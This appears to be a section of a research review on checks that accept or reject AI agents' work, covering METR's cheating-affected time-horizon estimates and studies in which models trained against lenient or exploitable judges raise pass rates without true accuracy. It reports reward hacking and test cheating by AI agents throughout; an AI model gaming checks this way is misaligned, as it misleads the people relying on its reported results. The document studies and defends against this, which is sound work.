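### When passing runs include cheating

A high success rate is hard to interpret when an agent looks for ways to pass without doing the task. METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes skilled people. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which it detected cheating:

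| Runs with detected cheating count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness, though it notes that prompts and task wording can affect the rate. A gate that accepted every passing run would effectively use the number in the last row. Even the number in the first row could be too high if METR missed some of the cheating.

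### Training against the gate

Training can make occasional false acceptances frequent. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had small Qwen3 models answer school mathematics problems, judge their own answers without seeing the correct ones, and train on those verdicts. A hidden check compared the final answers with an answer key not used in training.

Training the main model on the judge's rewards raised its pass rate from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed near 20%. In one full run, the judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards. The judge was already unreliable before training, as these figures imply that about 72% of the answers it accepted were wrong then and about 79% afterwards. When Zhou rewarded agreement with the answer key instead, accuracy rose by 3 percentage points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed, so the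 judge's rewards caused the wider gap in the first case.

The experiment deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's written reasoning. The gap can never exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so it has less room to grow when the model is more accurate. With step-by-step reasoning, the model started at 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was only 9 percentage points. But the judge still accepted 54% of the remaining wrong answers, so an accurate agent can keep the gap small even when the gate is weak.

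When judges from three model families had to agree, they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run and an average of 65% over three runs, as one would expect if their errors are correlated. Making a single judge commit to its own answer before using the candidate's reduced false acceptances from 72% to about 1%, and they stayed at zero when Zhou used this judge for training. The method needs a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that a program can compare exactly, so it suits arithmetic better than an audit of someone's subscriptions.

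The type of error may matter more than how often it occurs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and found that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger may ruin it. In one study, a model scored 72% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of its training questions were wrong, and 76% when all of them were right. In another, a planted flaw that the model could trigger at will reduced the model's success rate from 85.6% to 0.6%.

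*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) found a smaller decline with a checker that was too lenient. The experiment trained a model to explain decisions and scored it with an exact checker throughout. Training on the exact score raised that score from 0.731 to 0.871. Training on the lenient checker's score lowered the exact score to 0.667, while the lenient score was 0.940.

Results are mixed for programs that test answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a set of coding tests that accepted some wrong programs, but wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 training steps. On a logic benchmark, the checker's score and the true score began to diverge after about 250 steps. *Maestro Order* does not account for this possibility. A fixed program always accepts the same set of wrong answers, but an agent can learn to produce them more often, which raises the measured false acceptance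 rate.

Training against a learned verifier can also work. In *CriticHack* (2026), simulated robots trained against a fixed verifier built for their task. Their true success rate rose by about 16 percentage points over six training runs, and they didn't handle the wrong object more often. The verifier was trained partly on data from robots that had trained against other learned rewards, so that data may have included the failures such training tends to produce.

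### What the replies cost

A hidden check like Zhou's can reveal that a gate is getting worse, but it requires a second source of truth that stays out of training. If developers repeatedly choose the model that does best on the hidden check, they put selection pressure on that check too.

Developers can also repair the checker before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* recommends comparing the checker with a stricter one, fixing the errors this reveals, and testing the repaired checker on held-out cases. Gupta and Joshi cite a project that repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for only $3.60. Model judges are harder to repair. In one study, further training of the judge cut the average number of false acceptances during a run from 655 to 42, but a new search for weaknesses still produced false acceptance rates of 9 to 31%.

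A stricter judge can discourage correct answers as well as wrong ones. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), models earned 1 point for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and half a point for "I don't know". One judge initially accepted 70 to 80% of answers, so guessing scored higher on average than "I don't know", and the models learned to answer everything. If a stricter judge accepts only 35%, guessing scores lower on average, but a model may also withhold correct answers that the judge is likely to reject.

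Limits on retries are easy to enforce, but they can waste good work. More than half of the ordinary placements behind the file-transfer gate needed a second round. A limit of one or two retries may be sensible when the agent gets no useful feedback, and a higher one makes sense if each refusal includes a specific error to fix.

Audits of accepted claims measure the share that are wrong, which is what the gate's users care about, but someone may have already relied on a wrong claim by the time an audit finds it. If 300 randomly chosen acceptances contain no errors, the true share of errors is below about 1% with 95% confidence. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) compared random audits with groups of verifiers in a simplified model. Audits used few resources but reduced errors only slightly. Groups reduced errors much more but needed a separate call to every member for each claim.

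Audit results can also help retrain the gate. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, adding execution results to the learned verifier's training data raised the true score of the programs it selected from 0.154 to 0.306. Without the new data, the score fell to 0.125.

Audits can become less informative as the agent improves, according to *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026). Suppose an airline screens an agent's refunds before accepting them, partly with a model that checks the amounts. The agent learns to get nearly every amount right, and most of the remaining bad refunds go to the wrong card. An audit that compares the amount checker's verdicts with whether the whole refund was correct will make the checker look worse, although it may detect wrong amounts as well as ever. Retraining the checker on these outcomes could make it worse at detecting wrong amounts. The airline should label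 amount errors separately and keep old examples of them for testing.

### What would settle whether the replies hold

Most of the training evidence comes from mathematics and code. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and none examined training against checks of an agent's work over many steps. Only seven tested a defence against exploitable false acceptances during training.

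A better experiment would use realistic agent tasks, such as refunds and file transfers, in a simulated service that keeps its own record of what happened. Researchers would measure false acceptances and false rejections on the first attempt, after several retries, after selection from larger and larger sets of candidates, and at regular intervals during training. The gates should include a state check, a transcript judge and an investigating agent, and a control group should train on the true outcome. Each gate would run with and without hidden checks, retry limits and audits, at the same total cost.

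The researchers would need about 2,200 false claims at each stage to distinguish a false acceptance rate of 5% from 7%. They should also repeat the training with several model families and keep measuring well after the scores level off, because a gate that works for 200 steps may still fail later.
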